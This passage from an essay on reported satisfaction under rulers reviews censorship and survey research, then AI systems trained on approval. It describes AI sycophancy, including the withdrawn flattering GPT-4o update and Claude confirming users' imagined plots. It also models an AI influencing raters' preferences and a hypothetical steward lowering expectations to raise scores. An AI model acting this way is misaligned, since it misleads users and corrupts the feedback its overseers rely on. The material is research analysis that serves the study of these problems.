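Related findings have done poorly in later tests. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, Kay among them, repeated an earlier experiment in which people who felt that they lacked control over their lives had turned to belief in a controlling God. With 829 participants in the Netherlands and the United States, the effect did not appear. The study concerned the same broad idea as the emigration experiments, that people defend external systems to relieve a feeling of helplessness, though it did not test those experiments themselves. Mark Brandt's *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013) used surveys of 151,794 people in the United States and around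 the world to test a related claim, that people at the bottom defend the social order more than people at the top. The average relationship was close to zero or in the opposite direction. So people may well come to view particular rules more favourably when they can't change them, but there is little reason to expect the worst-off to be a government's strongest supporters.

### Uncensored news

The clearest experiment on information took place in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave randomly chosen university students free software for reaching websites that the Chinese government blocks, and followed them for 18 months. The other students stayed behind the censors' barrier. Some of those with the software also received encouragement for four months to visit Western news sites, including rewards for answering quizzes about the news.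 The researchers recorded what the students with access looked at, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they read. (The project involved about 1,800 students, though the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* gives 1,400.)

Free access on its own had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and those who did seldom read foreign news. Students who were also encouraged to read it did so, and kept reading after the encouragement ended. Their earlier lack of interest therefore came from not knowing what foreign news offered, rather than from a settled preference, and access alone had not changed that.

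The students who read foreign news learned more about current events. They also became more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and more of them planned to leave China, according to the American Economic Association. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, reports that access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all outcomes combined. The shift was moderate but lasting, and four months of encouragement were enough to start it.

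Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that the students lacked awareness of their options, not just a connection. A government that unblocked foreign news sites and counted the visitors would therefore probably conclude, wrongly, that its citizens were content with the news they had. The students also passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access, because few people look for the information and those who find it don't spread it far.

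Insincerity can't easily explain these results. Both groups answered the same surveys in the same city, and cautious students in the encouraged group would have hidden their new doubts, making the measured effect too small. The researchers rewarded accurate predictions about economic growth, which gave students a reason to report their real expectations. Some students may have said what they thought the study's sponsors wanted to hear, but students kept reading after the rewards stopped, which suggests real interest. As with the textbooks, the participants were students at good universities, and nobody knows whether a fifty-year-old factory worker would respond the same way.

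*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) tests for a similar effect by combining Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with data on the spread of fast mobile internet through 2,232 regions. On average, approval of the government fell as more people in a region gained access. The drop occurred only in countries that didn't censor the internet, and it was larger where the government controlled newspapers and television.

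The evidence favours better information as the reason approval fell, although the internet could also have raised people's standards by showing them how others live. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents that exposed politicians' offshore wealth, and after other corruption scandals, people saw more corruption in their government if their region had fast mobile internet. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that approval rose with access. If access simply made people more demanding, approval should have fallen there too. In Europe, votes changed as well as survey answers, with parties in power losing votes to populist opponents as mobile internet spread.

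Telephone companies built networks first where customers had money, so internet access did not spread at random. Comparing regions over time removes fixed differences between them, but not everything else that changed as the networks spread. Governments that censor the internet usually also frighten people, so the absence of an effect in those countries may mean that people learned nothing new, or that they learned something and kept quiet.

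### Answers people are afraid to give

None of these studies measures directly how many people are lying. A method called the list experiment does. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups and show one group, say, three harmless statements. The other group sees the same three and a sensitive fourth, such as "I support the Communist Party". People say only how many of the statements they agree with, and never which ones. The estimate is

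share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count in the second group − average count in the first

If the averages are 2.7 and 2.1, about 60 per cent support the party, and no interviewer can tell which individuals do.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70 per cent in the list experiments. The researchers think even the lower figures may be too high, because some people may not trust the method to protect them. Most of the country still appears to support the party, but up to two in five of those who say they do may not mean it.

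Fear doesn't always distort answers this much. Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, estimated from list experiments that about 80 per cent of Russians supported their president in early 2015, within 10 points of the direct answers. They also found signs that the method can underestimate support slightly, since people tend to undercount items on longer lists. Some of the gap in China may also come from this undercounting.

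These figures matter less for the studies of Chinese students by Cantoni and colleagues and by Chen and Yang, which estimated differences between groups. If both groups overstate their approval by 25 points, the difference between them is still right. The figures matter much more to anyone who cites the level of approval itself, as governments usually do.

### What villagers know about corruption

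The evidence so far concerns ways approval can change without any change in how well rulers behave. But people also notice some of what their rulers do. Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, compared Indonesian villagers' beliefs about corruption in a local road project with an independent measure of what officials had taken. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, estimated the materials, prices and wages, and counted the difference between the estimated total and the village's reported spending as missing money.

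Villagers' opinions reflected actual corruption, but only weakly. More people suspected corruption where more money was missing, and villagers could tell corruption in the road project from corruption in the village generally. However, a 10 per cent increase in missing spending went with an increase of only about 0.8 per cent in the chance that a villager thought there was corruption in the project.

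Olken traced part of this weakness to officials hiding their theft where villagers were least likely to see it. Villagers could notice an inflated price for sand or gravel because they knew roughly what such things cost. They could not easily tell whether a road contained as much gravel as the accounts claimed, and officials mostly stole by billing for materials that never arrived. Some opinions were also biased. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption although less money was missing there, perhaps because neighbours trusted one another less. Some villagers may also have been afraid to tell an interviewer their suspicions, which would further weaken the connection. But fear alone wouldn't explain why they detected high prices better than missing gravel.

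The comparison came from a larger experiment in just over 600 villages, which Olken described in *Monitoring Corruption*. In some villages the government announced that it would certainly audit the project, when the usual chance was 4 per cent, and missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. In others, the organisers encouraged more villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages, which villagers could check against their own pay, but had no effect on missing materials.

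## AI systems that influence the people who rate them

Because its developers use people's approval to train it, an AI system can come to behave in ways that win approval without anyone planning it. A government that wants to be more popular has to take steps such as rewriting textbooks or blocking websites.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. They then adjust it with the help of human judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline a common method, which works like this:

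1. People compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the preference model.

The people who rate AI systems may be hired for the job or may be ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. Developers now also train on synthetic examples built from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

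People's approval is useful because they tend to prefer clear and correct answers, but they also like being agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that matched the user's views over a correct one. Training on such preferences can make a model favour agreement over accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should put his savings into a restaurant. If he and many others rate encouragement up and doubts down, training will make encouragement more common. The encouragement may also make him surer of his plan before he rates the answer, in which case the answer has influenced its own rating.

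In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable results. Many of the complaints that followed included screenshots, which may have made the flattery easier to recognise because readers saw it directed at someone else.

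### A judge who changes

Computer scientists usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. This description assumes that the preferences of whoever does the scoring stay the same.

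Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the "cognitive states" the person could be in, which cover beliefs and emotions as well as preferences
- *A*, the system's possible actions
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to *θ*′ after action *a*
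- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that the person would give that step when in cognitive state *θ*

The same step can now have several scores, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. Someone must decide which version of the person does the scoring before the scores can be totaled. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every version of the person that the system's actions could produce.

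Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step a system can expose him to conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at +10. Converted Bob scores exposure at +100 and inaction at −100. Each version also has a view about what should happen to the other. Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he becomes a believer, and converted Bob wants them even if he recovers. Over three steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals are:

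| Who judges | Expose Bob at every step | Do nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = **+100** | 10 + 10 + 10 = **+30** |
| The original Bob | −100 − 100 − 100 = **−300** | **+30** |
| Bob as he ends up | 100 + 100 + 100 = **+300** | **+30** |

Only the original Bob's scores favour leaving him alone. If Bob judges each step as it happens, exposure scores lower at first, with a total of 0 after two steps against 20 for inaction. It is ahead from the third step, and its lead grows by 90 with every step after that. If the final Bob judges, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone even when there is only one step. Yet every score in the table is sincere, and the converted Bob really is satisfied.

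One objection is that −100 is too small. If Bob is horrified at the thought of spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his objection to the first step should grow with the number of years, and it would then outweigh the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, natural Bob could raise his again, and this would never end. That is a good answer if the Bobs are exaggerating to win, but it is less convincing if natural Bob's horror is sincere. Even a sincere score, though, would protect him only if he could foresee the conversion when he gave it, and a user who clicks on a video rarely can.

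A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired she dislikes nudges, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but disapprove of influencing Bob. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts that the scores leave out. In Bob's case these presumably include whether the theories are true. A graph of rising satisfaction under a government has the same limitation, because either kind of change could produce it.

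Carroll and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so the examples show what could happen, not how often it does. Their model also assumes that the system's designers know how every version of the person would score every action. In practice, designers would have to estimate these scores, which makes the real problem harder.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system, and find a serious weakness in each.

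| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Rewards any change that she ends up endorsing |
| Initial reward | The person as she started | Can hold her to her first views, or push her into a life she will hate |
| Natural-shifts reward | The versions of her that would have arisen without the system, weighted by their probability | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that course, and can still push her off it |
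| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the course of her cognitive states unchanged | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Ignores later costs and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that someone has picked as the right judge | Someone has to pick it, and the system may still move her away from it |
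| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could arise | Often permits only inaction |

Existing systems come close to several of these. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses something like real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training on human comparisons of finished answers resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. These are only resemblances, since a hired rater who reads someone else's conversation, for example, is not the person it changed.

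Relying on a person's original judgement is sometimes the safe choice, but not always. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. When she asks for a burger a month later, there is a good case for refusing. But Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet and would loathe the life once he had it. An assistant that serves the original Derek will urge him to become a poet and to stay one, although he scores every step of that life at −10. And if Bob is already a believer when he starts using the system, serving the "original" Bob means keeping him one, even if he later begins to doubt.

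Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't remove the problem either. A system that plans one step ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes ten. But it may serve clickbait, misleading headlines that attract clicks now and lose the reader's trust later, because it doesn't count that later loss. YouTube tried longer planning partly for this reason. With Bob, longer planning creates the problem, since exposing him increases the system's reward only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two versions of a person and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run than the unchanged one, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her.

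ParetoUD builds on what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy *π* passes if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

*EU*_θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*_θ(*π*_inaction) for every *θ* in Θ

Here *EU*_θ is the expected total score according to version *θ*. ParetoUD then rules out any policy that could be improved for one version without loss to the others. It allows some influence, so a tutor may teach a girl to read if she wants to learn and is glad of it afterwards. But natural Bob likes inaction best, so any exposure lowers his total, and ParetoUD allows only inaction in his case. For the same reason, the trainer may not nudge Diana.

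Carroll and colleagues accept that their criterion is very cautious. It also gives a veto to versions of a person who exist only because someone manipulated them. If a betting app could turn a man into a compulsive gambler, the gambler he might become can veto a policy of keeping betting advertisements away from him. The criterion also requires a clear definition of inaction. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a government that does nothing about schools still shapes what children grow up wanting. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice and recommend extra caution where it is.

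### What users of Claude approved of

Sharma and colleagues examined whether people give high ratings to conversations that may be distorting their judgement. They studied Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, and asked whether a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really her own, or to actions that didn't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion. For example, a man who asks Claude to decide whether his wife is a good person, and accepts its verdict, gives it an opportunity to replace his values, even if it doesn't.

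The researchers drew 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and a larger one graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as agreeing. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

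In the conversations that threatened users' beliefs, Claude's more common fault was agreeing too readily with what users already suspected. It seldom invented falsehoods. Some users described ordinary coincidences as signs of a plot against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others asked for verdicts on a partner's character, or for messages to a lover that they then sent unchanged. Users usually asked for this help and rarely objected to what they got.

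To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In cases where distortion seemed to have happened, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those whose value judgements or actions seemed distorted gave ratings well below average.

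One explanation is that people notice a bad message when it goes wrong. A man who sends his girlfriend a text that Claude wrote, and finds that she has blocked him, has reason to regret it. Some users who sent such messages wrote things like "it wasn't me". Someone who has come to believe that her colleagues are spying on her may get no such warning, and she has no reason to blame Claude as long as she thinks the evidence persuaded her. Flattery of this kind often influences people covertly, since she would trust Claude's agreement less if she knew that it tended to agree with anyone.

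But the way the researchers identified these cases partly explains the ratings. They often recognised distorted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give fewer thumbs-up. They also took remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and pleased users make such remarks. So the contrast in ratings is weaker evidence of how people in general react to distortion than it seems. This is less of a problem for the higher ratings of conversations with mere potential for distortion, because the researchers didn't need the user to express gratitude or regret to classify them.

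Sharma and colleagues give other reasons for caution. People who rate conversations may differ from people who don't, and they are more likely to leave a rating when an answer is very good or very bad. A rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Someone in distress may be grateful for any reply. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's assistant, Claude, and their automatic grading made mistakes. They also found that potentially distorting conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, but couldn't say whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who give feedback had changed.

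Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked for the company, including Sharma, who carried out the analysis, and its models did the grading. The researchers published the grading instructions but not the conversations. The company had little reason to exaggerate the unwelcome finding that people like these conversations. The reassuring finding that severe cases are rare deserves more caution, because it depends on where the researchers drew the line for "severe".

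Whether such ratings cause harm depends on how developers use them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited bad answers, such as a request to settle a moral question for the user, and had Claude produce 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the best reply from progressively larger groups. As the groups grew, the share of its picks that took over the user's judgement should have risen if the model favoured such replies and fallen if it disfavoured them.

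The share hardly changed. The preference model didn't show the preference that users' thumbs-up clicks suggested, but it did little to correct for it. The result is tentative, because the prompts were artificial and the model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to very similar ones. Sharma and colleagues think the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured because of these labelling errors.

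### Experiments on flattery and persuasion

A randomised experiment can show how similar people react to different answers, a comparison the Claude study lacked. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They then compared the effects of flattering and more critical advice in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model.

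People who received the flattering advice became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some of them may have been in the right, but the experiment assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have been equally at fault on average, and the extra conviction came from the flattery. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so it can't show how many apologies the flattery prevented. It still gives stronger evidence than the Claude ratings do that people can prefer advice that makes their judgement worse.

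AI systems can also change people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026) that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, so the effect went beyond what people told researchers. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and prompting models to persuade made them more persuasive, but the methods that helped most also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who rewarded a model only for changing people's minds could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

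Persuasion can also correct mistakes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob. If the participants had been the only judges, a system that talked them out of a false theory and one that talked them into it might both have scored well. To tell the two apart, an observer has to check whether the claims were true and whether the arguments hold up against the contrary evidence.

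### Proposals for governing changes in preference

Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that Carroll and colleagues' cautious criterion would recommend inaction too often to be useful. In *Constructive Alignment*, they treat influence on people's preferences as normal and say designers should set limits on it. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. They would have the system maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints on how it may change her.

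One constraint, inner coherence, limits how far the system may set a person's layers of preference against each other. Kanwal and Tran add up the conflict over time:

*J* = Σ γᵗ *D*(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε

Here *D* measures how strongly the layers conflict at time *t*, γ is a number up to 1 that can give distant conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. An app that tempts a woman to gamble with money she is saving for her children would raise *D*, because her wants would conflict with her values. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that she not regret the whole course of events too much when she looks back on it.

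Neither of these would protect Bob. Kanwal and Tran measure regret from the standpoint of the person's last preference state, so the final Bob judges his own conversion and gives it the highest possible score. He may also feel little inner conflict if the theories have changed his values as well as his opinions. Protecting him would depend on the other conditions they propose, that a person's changing values should be well grounded in facts and bounded against manipulation. Both are much harder to measure than regret. But their model records a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, which Carroll and colleagues combine in a single cognitive state. A designer could then ask what Bob would want if someone corrected his beliefs, as in an information test.

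It also separates the system's own choices from how designers and institutions set up the interaction, such as which options appear on the screen. This would help show who is responsible for a change in what people want. If a benefits website hides the appeals form, the fault lies with the officials who designed the page, not with the assistant that answers questions on it.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are more worried that assistants will stop people's values from changing. In their mathematical model, each person has an assistant that keeps a picture of her values and slowly updates it. The assistant's influence also pulls her towards that picture. Meanwhile the conditions around her change, and so do the values that would suit them. With one dimension of value, and leaving out friends and random exploration, the model comes down to two rules:

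- her new values = her values + α × (the assistant's picture − her values) + *w* × (suitable values − her values)
- the new picture = (1 − λ) × the old picture + λ × her values

Suppose that she and the assistant's picture both start at 0, and a change in conditions moves the suitable value to 1. Let α be 0.5, and let *w* and λ each be 0.1. After three rounds she has reached about 0.16, compared with about 0.27 without the assistant. The assistant's picture has reached only about 0.02, but it still resembles her closely, and in the model people use assistants that resemble them. If the model's sensitivity to mismatch is 1, the chance that she uses hers is still about 98 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant suit each other well while both lose touch with the conditions around them. In their simulations, assistants that adapt to change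 do better than ones that hold firmly to an old picture.

The equations describe imaginary people, and the results depend on assumptions about how strongly assistants influence their users. The equations also assume that some set of values suits the conditions best, which is what people disagree about in politics. But the trust trap is a useful warning for anyone who treats frequent use as a sign that a system is serving people well.

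In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should not be aligned to people's preferences. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A teacher, for example, should leave pupils able to read and reason, even if the pupils would give higher ratings to a teacher who let them play. Such standards remove the reward for making the judges easier to please, since the system is no longer judged only on their satisfaction. But someone still has to convene the negotiations, and a system that is already good at persuasion could influence those too.

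### Rating a chatbot and living under a steward

None of these studies observed people whose housing, income or news an AI system controlled. A user can close a chatbot, try a competitor's or show the conversation to a friend. OpenAI's customers could complain in public about the flattering update, and the company could go back to an earlier version. People who live under a steward may have no other to compare it with, and its influence could last for decades instead of minutes. They may also praise it out of fear, which hardly affects someone rating a chatbot's advice about a quarrel.

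A steward can also raise its ratings by changing people's conditions, which is partly a safeguard because better housing is a good way to win approval. But a steward that developers retrain every year on a satisfaction survey would gain as much from lowering tenants' expectations as from building homes, if both raised the score equally. Suppose that building 10,000 flats would raise satisfaction by five points for £1 billion, and that a year of friendly messages explaining why long waits are normal would raise it by the same amount for £10 million. A system rewarded for approval per pound would send the messages. It could do so without being told to deceive anyone, and the messages might even be true.

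Nobody knows how large such effects would be. Tenants can see their own damp walls, so it may be harder to change their minds about those than about a stranger's theory. But they might depend almost entirely on what the steward told them about things they rarely see for themselves, such as how it ranks applicants for a flat. The students in Beijing had little interest in foreign news until someone encouraged them to read it, and people who got most of their news from an AI steward could have just as little interest in what it left out.

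## What a satisfied report is worth when the ruler controls the conditions

If a steward can please tenants either by building flats or by lowering their expectations, their reported satisfaction is weaker evidence that it governs well. A small calculation with invented numbers can show how much weaker, assuming everyone answers sincerely.

Suppose a ruler is either good or bad, and an observer thinks each equally likely. People are satisfied with probability 0.8 under a good ruler and 0.2 under a bad one. A satisfied report is therefore 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as probable under a good ruler as under a bad one, and this number is its likelihood ratio. The observer multiplies the odds by this ratio, so one satisfied report raises even odds that the ruler is good to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

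Adaptation changes these figures by contenting some of the people who would otherwise complain. If *s* is the share of people who would be satisfied without it, and it contents a share *a* of the rest, then

share satisfied = *s* + *a*(1 − *s*)

The table gives the results under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Satisfied under a good ruler | Satisfied under a bad ruler | Chance that the ruler is good after one satisfied report | Chance after one complaint |
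|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Case A: contents three quarters of the discontented under either ruler | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Case B: contents three quarters, but only under the bad ruler | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| Case C: contents 90 per cent, but only under the bad ruler | 0.80 | 0.92 | 47% | 71% |

In Case A a satisfied report is weak evidence that the ruler is good, but a complaint is as strong evidence of a bad ruler as it would be without adaptation. Five people in 100 complain under the good ruler and 20 under the bad one, so a complaint is four times as probable under the bad ruler. Adaptation doesn't change this ratio, because it removes the same fraction of complaints under both. A large survey also helps. If 95 of 100 people who answer independently are satisfied, the odds favour the good ruler by about 12,000 to 1. But the observer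 has to know what satisfaction rate to expect under each ruler, because 80 per cent is typical of a bad ruler in Case A and of a good one without adaptation.

In Case B, even a very large survey can't distinguish the good ruler from the bad one, because people give the same answers under both. In Case C, satisfaction counts slightly against the ruler and a complaint counts in the ruler's favour, because people under the bad ruler have almost stopped complaining.

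Which case applies depends on why people adapt. If they get used to things no matter who governs them, Case A may be close to the truth. Cases B and C become more likely if contentment comes from things that bad rulers do more often, such as censoring news or making decisions look irreversible. Laurin's experiments suggest that making a decision look irreversible can itself win acceptance. People may also adapt more easily under good rulers, perhaps because they believe honest explanations of why something can't be done. If adaptation made three quarters of the discontented people satisfied under the good ruler only, the likelihood ratio of a satisfied report would rise from 4 to 4.75.

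The calculation for large surveys also assumes that each answer adds new information. If everyone in a province gets the news from the same source, a thousand satisfied people may be repeating one broadcast, and their answers are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

### Ninety per cent, ten years later

A steward takes over a province and abolishes the elected assemblies in which villagers had decided how to spend money on roads, water and schools. Ten years later, 90 per cent of people sincerely say they are satisfied with how the province is run. The steward concludes that nobody needs the assemblies.

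If the observer interviewed only 100 people and 90 were satisfied, the survey would be overwhelming evidence for the steward under the no-adaptation figures, but would favour a bad ruler by about 30 to 1 under the figures in Case C. So the observer has to find out how people came to be satisfied, and can use the three kinds of test described earlier.

A formation test would examine how the steward influenced people's opinions of the assemblies. Perhaps schoolbooks now describe the assemblies as corrupt and the steward has closed the newspaper that defended them. Aytac interprets Williams's critical theory principle as a rule against circular reasoning. If people trust the steward only because its schools taught them to, they have no independent way of checking whether it deserves their trust.

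Some people will never have thought about the matter, and Colburn doesn't require them to. In his example, a gifted geneticist and pianist pursues a cure for cancer without ever consciously comparing the two careers. She still endorses her choice implicitly, because she knew of the alternative and could have explained why she didn't take it. A fifty-year-old villager who used to attend the assembly might endorse the new system in this way, but a twenty-year-old who knows the assemblies only from a schoolbook probably can't.

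Aytac also raises a harder case, in which a ruler's treatment of one group makes another group loyal. Suppose herders in the hills used to win most of the assembly votes, and the steward abolished the assemblies and had its police break up the herders' protests. Farmers in the valley, who had resented the herders, came to see the steward as one of their own. Aytac argues that people who accept a ruler because of such a shared identity may be biased, but the ruler hasn't dominated them, since it used its power against somebody else. This is a fair objection to treating the farmers as victims, but their approval is still little evidence of how the steward treats the herders. If the herders are a tenth of the population and only they are dissatisfied, a survey will show that 90 per cent of people are satisfied.

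The herders' complaints don't settle the question either. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015), an article on Williams's political theory, notes his view that anyone who feels aggrieved can demand a justification, so a demand doesn't prove that the ruler owes one. Someone would have to investigate what the herders lost.

A counterfactual test would check whether people would use the assemblies if they were restored, whether they would want them if they knew what the assemblies had done, and whether people who grew up with assemblies value them. The answers might differ by age, since older villagers who lost interest are like Bramble among the three foxes and younger ones are more like Clay. The province could restore assemblies in twenty villages, with their old budgets, and let each village vote after two years on whether to keep its assembly.

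A flourishing test can be applied without asking people whether they are satisfied. Villagers used to control part of the budget and now don't, so they have lost some of the political control on Nussbaum's list. The steward may argue that political control doesn't belong on the list, but it can't deny the loss. The same test might show that roads and schools have improved, which would count in the steward's favour.

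| Test | What it needs | How the steward could spoil it | What it could still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Records of lessons, news and punishments, and people whom the steward's campaigns didn't reach | Destroy the records, or reach everybody at once | Which groups' approval depends on the steward's influence, if some people escaped it |
| Counterfactual | A real offer of assemblies, or trustworthy information about them | Restore assemblies without budgets, then cite the empty seats | That people want assemblies, if they come even under poor terms |
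| Flourishing | A standard that the steward didn't write, and measurements it can't alter | Pick the indicators, set low thresholds or run the statistics office | Losses that outsiders can see directly, such as the villages' lost control of their budgets |

A test that the steward has spoiled can still produce useful evidence against the steward. If villagers crowd into assemblies that have no money to spend, they are clearly interested, but if they stay away, the observer learns almost nothing, because they might have come if the assemblies had real budgets.

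### Earlier views and other populations

The steward's critics would have a much stronger case if someone had interviewed the villagers before it took over. A record held by an institution that the steward doesn't control would show what people wanted from the assemblies and how satisfied they were with particular services. If the interviewers had also used anchoring vignettes, researchers could repeat the same vignettes ten years later and see whether people's standards had changed.

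The record should also cover which kinds of influence people would accept. Carroll and colleagues note that in their model a person can object to being changed only indirectly, through the scores she gives to the system's actions. They suggest that letting people judge the changes directly might better capture which influence is legitimate. For example, before the steward arrived, villagers could say that they would welcome public lessons on hygiene but not on why assemblies are bad. Ten years later, an observer could compare those wishes with what the steward did.

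People's earlier views are a useful record, but they should not be decisive, as the case of Derek, the would-be poet, showed. Villagers may have liked their assemblies for bad reasons, such as prejudice against a neighbouring village, or because the previous government taught them to.

Updating the record every year may not avoid this problem because, as Carroll and colleagues warn, a person whom a system has already changed may ask to stay as she is. The record should therefore keep the original answers alongside the new ones. It also provides little information about people who were children when the steward took over. After ten years, that group includes every adult under 28.

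Comparison populations help with both problems. Carroll and colleagues point out that a claim of influence always needs an answer to the question "relative to what?" In their definition, a system influences people if their views develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing:

P(how views develop | the system's policy) ≠ P(how views develop | inaction)

Comparing this steward's rule with keeping the assemblies is more useful than comparing it with doing nothing. A similar neighbouring province that kept its assemblies can serve as the comparison. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in both provinces supported the assemblies at the start. Ten years later, 65 per cent still do in the neighbouring province, but only 30 per cent do in the steward's. If nothing else caused the difference, the steward's rule lowered support by 35 points.

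That figure includes changes of mind that had good causes and ones that had bad causes. Some villagers may have changed their minds because they noticed that roads improved once the assemblies stopped arguing over them, and others because of the schoolbooks. Under Carroll and colleagues' criterion of unambiguous desirability, the change would be acceptable only if it suited both the villagers who still wanted assemblies and those who no longer did.

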